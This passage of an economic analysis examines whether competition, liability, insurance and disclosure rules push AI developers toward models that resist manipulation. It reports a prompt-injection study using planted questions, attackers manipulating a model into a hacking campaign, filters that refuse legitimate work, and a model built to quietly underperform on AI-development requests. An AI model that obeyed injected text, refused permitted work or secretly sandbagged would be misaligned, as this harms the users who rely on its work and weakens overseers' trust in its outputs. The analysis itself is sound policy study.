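Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race between developers. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

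If both players chose safely, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafely, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who had gone furthest at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of that player's choices that were unsafe.

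In a game of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose safely could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafely could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. After the opening round, participants nevertheless chose unsafely 64% of the time in the low-risk group and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups. Choosing unsafely could be reasonable, because a single unsafe move in nine rounds won the entire prize against someone who always chose safely, with a 10% chance of a setback even in the riskiest group.

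Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and neither was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which was added later, did choose unsafely more often. When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

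The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. Fernández Domingos and Han included race position in four versions of their main analysis. Falling behind was significantly associated with unsafe choices in only one version, and barely (p = 0.048). That association applied when both players had chosen safely in the previous round. In the two simplest versions, falling behind was associated with slightly fewer unsafe choices. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is more a reason to run another experiment than an established effect.

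Even a strong result would provide little evidence about companies. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, without colleagues, regulators or a reputation to protect. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment could not show how people would have behaved without a rival. Most importantly, the game had no buyers, so safe play reduced a player's own risk but never attracted a customer. The experiment therefore leaves open whether demand from buyers who pay for robustness could outweigh the pressure to hurry.

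### Whether newcomers can compete by being less safe

In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has to charge the price of the lowest-quality product until it has proved its quality. A good reputation therefore protects established firms, because newcomers have to take losses at the start to acquire one.

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, describe a market in which reputation is a burden on the established firm. Two companies each train a simple statistical model and decide how much of their data to devote to performance and how much to safety. The goals partly conflict, so safety work lowers performance. To avoid damage to its reputation, each company must keep safety violations below a limit, which is stricter for the established company. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume this difference on the grounds that some rules apply only to developers that use a lot of computing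 power, and that a model with many users is more likely to have its failures exposed.

The newcomer can then match the established company's performance with less data, provided that the established company has enough data that its safety work limits its performance. In a middle range, using a figure for language models, the data the newcomer needs grow as the established company's data to the power of 0.75, so if the established company collects ten times as much as before, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much as before to keep up. Beyond that range, the newcomer could enter even if the established company had unlimited data. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that easier entry may also lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

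Jagadeesan and colleagues, however, assume that customers choose only on performance. If a bank pays more for robustness, a newcomer that neglects it gives up some revenue. The newcomer's advantage also shrinks as safety and performance become easier to combine. OpenAI found that GPT-Red's attacks made its models more robust without increasing over-refusal, which suggests that safety and performance may not conflict much when it comes to resisting manipulation. A newcomer that succeeds also attracts scrutiny, as DeepSeek did when an American government body tested its models. Jagadeesan and colleagues study whether a newcomer can enter the market but don't examine whether it will last.

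### How the market of 2026 compares

Several features of today's market support the reputation argument. A few well-known companies make most of the models that businesses pay for, and they would find it hard to start again under new names. Customers buy continually and can leave quickly. Developers can recover their heavy spending on training only through future sales. Some of Ramp's firms pay more than one developer, so a rival's success need not mean losing a customer altogether. This keeps enmity (e) low in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

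Customers can judge a model's coding much more easily than its robustness, which fits the race argument. New models arrive every few months, and Anthropic's growth slowed when its models fell behind in the summer of 2026. There is no equally clear case of a developer losing business because its model gave in to manipulators. Cheap models that firms can download add to the pressure on prices, and therefore on the premium that makes honesty worthwhile.

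Racing has not stopped developers from improving robustness, as Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark show. But most other developers' models did far worse on it, so competition has not forced everyone to keep up. The results also don't show how much safer the models would have been if their developers had taken longer.

Competition is therefore most likely to help with failures that buyers notice soon and can trace to a particular model, such as a browser agent that sends out private emails on a stranger's instructions. It probably weakens the incentive to prevent rare failures that could surface years later. Regular, comparable attack tests would help buyers notice more failures. In the earlier example, if nothing else threatened the developer's business, raising the yearly chance of discovery from 10% to 100% would cut the premium needed to keep the developer honest from $35 to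 $3.50.

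## Who bears the loss when a model is manipulated

Competition can reward a developer only for preventing losses that its customers notice and care about. If someone manipulates the bank's assistant into helping defraud a pensioner who banks elsewhere, the bank may lose nothing and so have no financial reason to pay more for a model that would have refused. The sixth premise is that such losses reach the bank or the developer. Liability law is the main way to make that happen.

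### How liability puts a harm back into the price

Suppose manipulators use the bank's assistant to take $10,000 each from 50 outsiders a year, or $500,000 in all. A more robust model would halve those losses but cost the bank another $100,000 a year. If the bank owes the victims nothing, switching would save the outsiders $250,000 but leave the bank $100,000 worse off. If the bank has to compensate every victim, the better model saves it $250,000 in compensation and is worth buying. The developer then earns more from a safer model, even though it has never dealt with the victims.

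Under *strict liability*, the bank pays for the harm however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The better model costs $100,000 and prevents $250,000 of harm, so a bank that didn't buy it would be negligent under this test. But a court could find this only if somebody proved how often manipulation succeeds against each model. Strict liability avoids this problem because the bank pays either way and can decide for itself which precautions are worthwhile.

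Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability gives firms too little incentive when victims may not sue or when the firm can't pay in full. A firm's expected payment is

p × q × min(h, A)

where p is the chance of the harm, q the chance that the victims sue and win, h the size of the harm, and A the most the firm can pay.

Many victims of manipulation have a low chance, q, of winning compensation. The pensioner knows that a caller deceived her, but not that the caller got help from a bank's assistant. In the example, the robust model saves the bank $250,000 × q, so the bank buys it only if at least 40% of victims win compensation. Courts could correct for this by raising damages. If one victim in four succeeded, awards of four times the loss would restore the full incentive. American courts sometimes award more than the loss, but usually to punish outrageous conduct, and choosing a mediocre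 model would seldom qualify.

The limit on what a firm can pay matters most for disasters. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer's is at most $5 million. Halving the chance would be worth $50 million a year to society and $2.5 million to the developer. A precaution that instead reduced the harm to $20 billion would be worth $80 million a year to society and nothing to the developer, which would be bankrupt in both cases.

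### What the deployer owes its customer

A victim who is the bank's own customer at least knows to complain to the bank. The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, but it concerned an ordinary error, not manipulation.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the request.

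Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but never produced them. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

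A deployer therefore can't expect to escape liability by blaming its model, though a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Manipulation changes the other parts of the argument. A customer who talks the bank's assistant into an undeserved refund can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on its promise. An honest customer whose account details the assistant sends to a dishonest trader is in a much better position, but because her complaint is about an action rather than a misleading statement, she would have to rely on her contract, data protection law or another form of negligence. The bank could reply that the trader deceived it too, and the court would have to decide how much protection against such deception counts as reasonable care. *Moffatt* is little help there because nobody was trying to mislead the chatbot.

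The case also shows why q can be low even when the victim knows what happened. Moffatt spent about three months corresponding with the airline and waited until February 2024 for a decision, for less than $900. Many people would have given up or taken the $200 coupon that Air Canada offered. Banks face stricter rules on unauthorised payments, although several have tried to make customers bear the losses caused by outside agents they use.

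### What the bank can recover from the developer

Once the bank has compensated its customer, it might try to recover the money from the model's developer, but standard contracts leave it little chance. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the model "as is" and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They exclude lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. As far as the law allows, these limits apply even to negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement has a similar cap, but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes a 12-month cap for Google's Gemini models too.

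A bank that pays $100,000 a year for its model could therefore recover at most $100,000 of a $1 million leak. It would also need to show that the developer had broken a promise or a legal duty. Anthropic doesn't promise accuracy or freedom from errors, and it makes the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and needs human review. OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, so a bank might have a claim if the documentation had stated a particular attack success rate and the model did much worse.

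Both developers also offer an *indemnity*, a promise to pay if an outsider sues the customer. It covers claims that the service infringed intellectual property, such as a copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, extend this to the model's outputs, with exceptions. Neither company's standard indemnity covers a claim by someone whose money or data went to a manipulator.

The bank also indemnifies the developer. OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to the applications they build, so if the pensioner sued OpenAI over the bank's assistant, the bank might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to what they or their users submit to the model, which could include the trader's invoice. Neither contract applies the 12-month cap to indemnities, so the bank could owe the developer far more for a manipulated assistant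 than the developer could owe the bank.

Developers have accepted large liabilities when buyers cared enough. Several began offering copyright indemnities in 2023, when corporate customers feared lawsuits over training data. They have made no similar promise about manipulation, perhaps because buyers have not pressed for one. Developers may also be reluctant because they control their training data but not what the bank lets the assistant do, which largely determines the damage from manipulation.

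Large customers can negotiate better terms. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. This is weak evidence that customers are protected against losses from manipulation, because Anthropic's standard copyright indemnity is already uncapped.

These contracts alone don't make the sixth premise false. The bank is a party to the sale, and it still has a reason to look for a robust model if it has to bear the loss. But the developer has less to lose by exaggerating how robust its model is.

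### What the new European directive covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software companies strictly liable for defects in products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

Several of its rules suit cases of manipulation well. Courts must take security requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective. A criminal's contribution to the harm, such as exploiting a weakness in the product, doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim, and the maker can't exclude that liability by contract. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. Courts can order makers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively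 difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

The maker can still argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would be hard to argue about prompt injection, which developers describe in their own publications. Because a product is defective when it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, a better defence might be that nobody is entitled to expect a model that can't be manipulated.

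The directive is limited mainly by the kinds of damage it covers, which are death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used for professional purposes. If a hidden instruction made a home assistant delete a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. But if the instruction made the bank's assistant send the family's savings to a fraudster, they would probably have to rely on other laws.

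A business buyer therefore can't use the directive to recover the cost of refunds, staff time or lost customers from the developer. It may benefit indirectly if it sells a product that contains the model. Suppose a company puts a model into a household robot, and a manipulated robot injures someone. The company has to compensate the victim, but national law may let it recover part of that compensation from the model's developer if the model was the defective part. A bank with a refund assistant will rarely have such a claim.

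The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, including claims for harms the product directive does not cover. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. Europe has thus strengthened developers' incentive to prevent physical injury much more than their incentive to prevent fraud.

### What insurance could do, and what insurers are excluding

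Insurance could give the bank a reason to buy a robust model before anything goes wrong. The bank with 400 successful manipulations a year had an expected loss of $1.06 million, mostly from a rare leak, and a model twice as robust would have cut this to $530,000. An insurer that adds 25% for its costs and profit would charge $1,325,000 with the first model and $662,500 with the second. The better model would therefore lower the bank's premium this year, even if the bank had never had a leak.

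This works only if the insurer can tell the models apart. If half its customers use each model and it charges them all the same premium, that premium is $993,750. A bank then saves nothing on its premium by switching to the robust model. Insurance may also reduce the bank's interest in robustness, since the insurer now pays for the leak. A bank that already has the robust model would pay almost twice its expected loss for cover, so it may decide to go uninsured.

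At present, many insurers are withdrawing instead of adjusting their prices. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies, which cover harm that a business does to other people. All three remove cover for certain harms "arising out of" generative AI:

- The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
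- A narrower clause excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- A clause for products and completed work excludes bodily injury and property damage.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses. General liability policies would rarely have covered the bank's stolen refunds anyway, but the exclusions matter to people outside the contract. If a manipulated agent injures someone and the deployer has neither insurance nor much money, the victim may win in court and still not be paid.

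*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services. Other policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputed claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) warns that new exclusions could cause disputes too. For example, a trader's hidden instruction might make the assistant open a file, and a clerk might then approve a payment without looking. The insurer could say that the loss arose out of AI, and the bank could say that it arose out of the clerk's inattention.

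Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells insurers evidence about AI risks, says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports her finding that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally benefits if insurers think their existing methods are inadequate. But if she is even roughly right, an insurer learns little about a bank's AI assistant from the usual questions about passwords and backups.

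### Dedicated cover and the price of robustness

In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, designed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from faulty AI tools. Armilla assesses a model first, and the policy pays out if the model later performs worse than expected. This suits a chatbot whose answers get worse over time. But the policy could exclude a bank's losses from a model that was easy to manipulate from the start, unless the initial assessment included attacks by skilled testers.

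Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a different approach by Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that had just raised $10 million. Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions, and insure the remaining risk. It would have a strong reason to stop manipulation, because it would pay for the losses it failed to prevent. But it would be rewarding safeguards around the model, and if its monitoring were good enough, the model's own robustness might hardly affect the premium.

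No insurer appears to publish premiums that are lower for models with lower measured attack success rates. One reason is that insurers have few claims to learn from. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which firms that deploy AI barely appear. Suppose a firm with a fragile model makes a claim once every 50 years on average, and a firm with a robust one every 100 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, an insurer would need a year of records from about 2,400 firms of each kind, and most of those firms would have changed models by the end of that year.

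Insurers could set premiums using attack tests instead of claims data, as they can use crash tests for a new car. The insurance that comes with the AIUC-1 certificate is a step in this direction, but it would reward a developer for scoring above the pass mark only if the premium fell with every improvement.

Cyber insurance gives some grounds for optimism. After ransomware claims soared around 2020, insurers raised prices sharply and began to require precautions such as multi-factor authentication. Their task was easier than judging a model's resistance to manipulation, because an insurer can check whether a firm uses multi-factor authentication, and the answer doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Insurers of AI agents might require refund limits and human approval long before they made demands about the choice of model.

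### When the loss is too large to insure

An insurer can cover many separate accidents more easily than one accident that hits all its customers at once. Suppose it insures 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay $10 million a year and would face more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. If every firm uses the same model and a single attack works on all of them, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would need far larger reserves, which customers would pay for through their premiums.

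Nolan reports that Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company also says its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

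Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the statement is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But it is a rare admission from a developer that some possible harm exceeds what the company and its insurers could pay.

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. A similar pool for AI developers would give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety, because a careless rival could cost them money. The public would still bear the largest losses.

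### Harm to people outside the contract

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes this as a market failure. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace. Many of the victims are third parties, so the cost of developing a product does not reflect all the harm it does to society. The report's example is a system that lets people make intimate images of someone without her consent. The user gets the images and the developer may get a fee, while the victim bears the harm.

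It is less certain whether existing law can correct this. Victims can already sue AI companies, but the developer, the firm that built the application, the deployer and the user share responsibility. It can be hard to connect the harm to a particular design choice, especially when developers don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Agents that act with little human supervision make this harder.

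To be compensated, the pensioner would have to discover that an assistant had helped the fraudster, find out whose it was, and persuade a court that the bank owed a duty to someone who was not its customer. Courts are often reluctant to make firms protect strangers from purely financial losses. She would then have to show that the bank or the developer had been careless, and that the fraud would have failed otherwise. If she had a 50% chance at each of these five steps, given success at the earlier ones, she would have about a 3% chance of compensation. At that rate, the robust model from the first example would save the bank less than $8,000 a year in payments to outsiders, but cost $100,000.

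In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) makes a related complaint that the prospectus covers the risks of AI to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks of Anthropic's products to everyone else. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks and who has borne the losses. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the risks to the public. This would not compensate anyone, but it could help victims and courts connect a harm with its cause.

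### Whether the market punishes disclosure

Outsiders often depend on the developer to tell them that a model has been manipulated. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had manipulated Claude into carrying out much of a large hacking campaign. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a commentary from the Indian research institution Takshashila, argues that markets have historically punished such honesty. A company that reports misuse risks a lower valuation, regulators' attention and a worse reputation, while competitors that keep quiet avoid all three.

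A developer is better off keeping quiet if disclosure costs more than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of discovery. If disclosure costs $10 million, the penalty is $50 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of only $5 million. If the chance were 30%, the expected cost would be $15 million and the developer would be better off disclosing.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, in theory, buyers can push sellers to disclose by being suspicious of silence. Suppose five developers have had one, two, three, four and five serious incidents. Buyers know this range but not which developer is which, so they assume that a silent developer has had the average of three. The developers with one and two incidents gain by publishing their figures. The average among the rest is now four, so the developer with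 three publishes as well, and then the one with four. Only the developer with five stays silent, and buyers can infer that it has the worst record.

The argument depends on every developer knowing its own figure and being able to prove it. But a developer that hardly monitors its models can truthfully say it has found no misuse, and buyers may mistake its ignorance for safety. A developer that monitors carefully then has to report misuse that a careless rival would never find. This is a more serious version of Takshashila's objection, because markets could discourage developers from looking for misuse.

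The evidence that customers punish disclosure is thin. Anthropic made its disclosure while it was growing rapidly in Ramp's data. The popularity of its coding agent may have hidden some damage, but customers did not leave in large numbers. Takshashila also asked whether Anthropic would behave differently if it were listed on a stock exchange, and the company has since filed to sell shares. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". But shareholders can also sue a listed company for hiding a serious problem, so a listing increases the legal risk of both disclosing a problem and staying silent.

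Mandatory reporting would apply to every developer, so each would gain less by staying silent. Bengio and colleagues point to California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which both include serious-incident reporting, but consider it too early to judge their effects. Such rules concentrate on severe harm, so a fraud that cost one pensioner her savings would probably go unreported. California's reports also go to a state office rather than to buyers.

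Takshashila favours a database to which companies can report without fear of penalties, as India's guidelines on AI governance propose. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976, in which pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence and regulators usually waive the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Such reporting produces more information about accidents, but confidentiality could keep victims from learning whom to sue, which would lower q. As a compromise, regulators could waive fines for companies that report promptly but require them to tell the people harmed, who would remain free to claim compensation.

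## Which kinds of safety buyers pay for

If a developer doesn't expect a harm to lead to lawsuits or mandatory reports, it has little financial reason to prevent that harm unless customers pay it to. The seventh premise is that customers pay for the kinds of safety that society needs. But "safety" covers several properties of a model, and a customer such as a bank can gain from one while losing money on another.

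### Who gains and what the buyer gives up

| Safety property | Who gains | What the buyer may lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to prompt injection | The buyer and its customers | Some text that the model should have used | The bank's assistant ignores an instruction hidden in a trader's invoice |
| Refusal to help with weapons or cybercrime | Third parties | Legitimate work that the model refuses to do | A model won't write a program for breaking into computers, even for the bank's own security testers |
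| Honesty and staying within instructions | The buyer and third parties | Usually little, sometimes speed | An agent reports that it can't balance an account instead of inventing a figure |
| Precautions against rare catastrophes | Mostly people outside the sale | Privacy, ability or access | A developer stores customers' requests for a month to look for weapons projects |

Resistance to jailbreaks protects both the buyer and third parties. It saves a bank money when a customer tries to talk its assistant into an undeserved refund, and it protects strangers when a user wants help with a weapon.

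Honesty should be the easiest property to sell, because an invented figure harms a bank as much as anyone else who relies on it. Anthropic told customers in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of its September 2026 models, that the new model was less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit constraints while pursuing a user's goals.

Even resistance to prompt injection can make a model less accurate. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by planting questions in documents and giving models tasks that required the whole text. In one task, a model had to list the universities in a document, and the planted question named another university. A model that answered the question had followed the injection, while one that added the university to its list had correctly treated the question as text. A model that left the university out had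 resisted the injection by ignoring part of the document, which an ordinary attack test would count as a success.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, obeyed the planted questions 52.2% of the time and ignored them 3.5% of the time. With the SecAlign defence, it obeyed them 0.7% of the time but ignored them 29% of the time. None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences did well on both measures. Longer reasoning made models obey less often but hardly changed how often they discarded text.

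Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on what a hijacking costs a particular deployer compared with a lost piece of text. Suppose a firm's documents contain 10,000 sentences that look like instructions, and 1% of them are attacks. If the Llama model treated all of them as it treated the planted questions, SecAlign would prevent about 52 hijackings and lose about 2,500 harmless sentences. It would be worth using only if a hijacking cost about 49 times as much as a lost sentence. That is likely for an agent that moves money but unlikely for one that translates product reviews. (The planted questions did not adapt to the defence, so a real attacker might do better against it.)

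### What refusals cost

A bank that accepts some lost text in return for protection against prompt injection benefits from that protection itself. When a filter meant to stop weapons or cybercrime makes a model refuse the bank's legitimate request, the bank loses the work for the sake of protecting other people.

Suppose one request in a million comes from someone building a weapon, and a filter that stops such requests also blocks 1% of harmless ones. The filter then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If each wrong refusal wastes $1 of a customer's time, stopping one dangerous request costs customers $10,000. Stopping it would still be worth $100,000 to society if the request had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to $1 billion of harm. But the firms that lose the time get hardly any of that benefit, so each would rather buy a model without the filter.

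If the filter blocked 85% fewer harmless requests, the cost to customers would fall to $1,500. Customers therefore give developers a reason to make such filters more accurate, but not a reason to add them.

Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards, which offers a rare look at how much safeguards can reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users, such as people who defend computer systems. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable probably loses points when its filters redirect a task to an older model. Some of the roughly five-point gap could be due to chance, but it is large enough to matter to a buyer comparing models.

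Vetting reduces the harm from over-refusal for the customers who suffer most from it. It also separates two kinds of safety that buyers might otherwise have to accept together. A security firm that passes the checks can get the prompt-injection resistance of Anthropic's models with fewer of the limits that protect third parties.

### How customers got safeguards loosened

Fable 5, the first Fable model, came out in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!* describes filters that checked requests to the model for signs of hacking, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building advanced AI. It also reports Anthropic's warning that these precautions could hinder the model inappropriately.

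Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safety interventions. Perla's business benefits when firms use several models, but his complaint was common among software developers.

On 1 September, Anthropic made the filters intervene less often with Fable 5.1. Users of its coding agent could expect about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session. Interventions on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology fell by 85%. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* attributes the changes to customers' concerns about how often the model refused.

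Only part of this was a loss of protection for third parties. The biology figure covers harmless questions, and Fable 5.1 still passes requests about biological research to other models. The hacking figure is harder to interpret, because Anthropic presents the 60% as a fall in false alarms but says it comes partly from letting Fable 5.1 search for weaknesses in software, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Finding weaknesses helps defenders repair them, but it also helps attackers. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to write programs that exploit them. Neither Anthropic nor the outside testers it hired found a bypass of the new filters that the company rated as critical.

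OpenAI moved in the other direction the same day. It said that its forthcoming model, Astra, had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work and slow, pause or stop users' tasks. Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had reason to please customers. A developer under commercial pressure can evidently still keep an unpopular safeguard, at least for a while and for a model as capable as Astra.

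Customers objected even more strongly to a hidden precaution. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would, without telling users, do worse on requests about building advanced AI. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that recent models can speed up their own development. The precaution is meant to guard against a rare catastrophe in which AI improves faster than people can control it, but it also hinders Anthropic's competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the leading laboratory would stop using its own model for such work and everyone else would have access.

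Within days Anthropic promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic kept the limits, though Willison wanted it to drop them. The secrecy had put one kind of safety in conflict with another. If a model may do worse on purpose without customers knowing, they can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or a hidden rule, so they have less reason to trust any of its answers.

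### Who keeps the records

The other dispute was over customers' data. Many large firms had "zero data retention" agreements, under which a developer discards their requests and the model's answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* overrode those agreements from 9 June and required the company to keep requests and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered its most capable models. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

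Records help because misuse is easier to recognise over many requests than in one. Suppose a weapons project takes 100 requests, and an automated check flags 5% of them but also 0.1% of harmless ones. A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, because honest users vastly outnumber dangerous ones. But records let the developer count each user's flags and investigate only users with at least three in 100 requests. This would catch about 88% of such projects while investigating fewer than one in 6,000 honest users.

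Retaining customers' data as a safety measure mainly benefits outsiders, while the customer has to let another company store its secrets. Microsoft immediately limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5, according to *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026). *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the restriction applied to use through the coding tool GitHub Copilot, and that employees could still use Claude models with zero retention. This is unusually clear market evidence, because a large buyer turned down the more capable of a developer's models over a safety measure.

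Anthropic announced a replacement in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the records in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the records, but alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the records. The company worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay for storage and, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, have to find staff to handle the alerts. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement a month before Anthropic's announcement. In late November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its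 data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that business customers could now keep the records themselves.

The banks accepted monitoring once they controlled the data, perhaps because the new system looks for stolen login details as well as weapons projects, and a thief using a bank's account could harm the bank too. But the system may protect outsiders less than the June rule did. If a firm's own managers are misusing the model, the alert goes to the firm. A project spread over several firms' accounts could also be harder to spot if each firm sees only its own alerts. Anthropic maintains that the new system detects misuse as well as the best alternatives, but its announcement doesn't compare detection rates under the two arrangements.

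### A buyer that punished limits on use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later asked for access to Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to lift its contractual bans on using the model for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

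In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes as the first such designation of an American company. The designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

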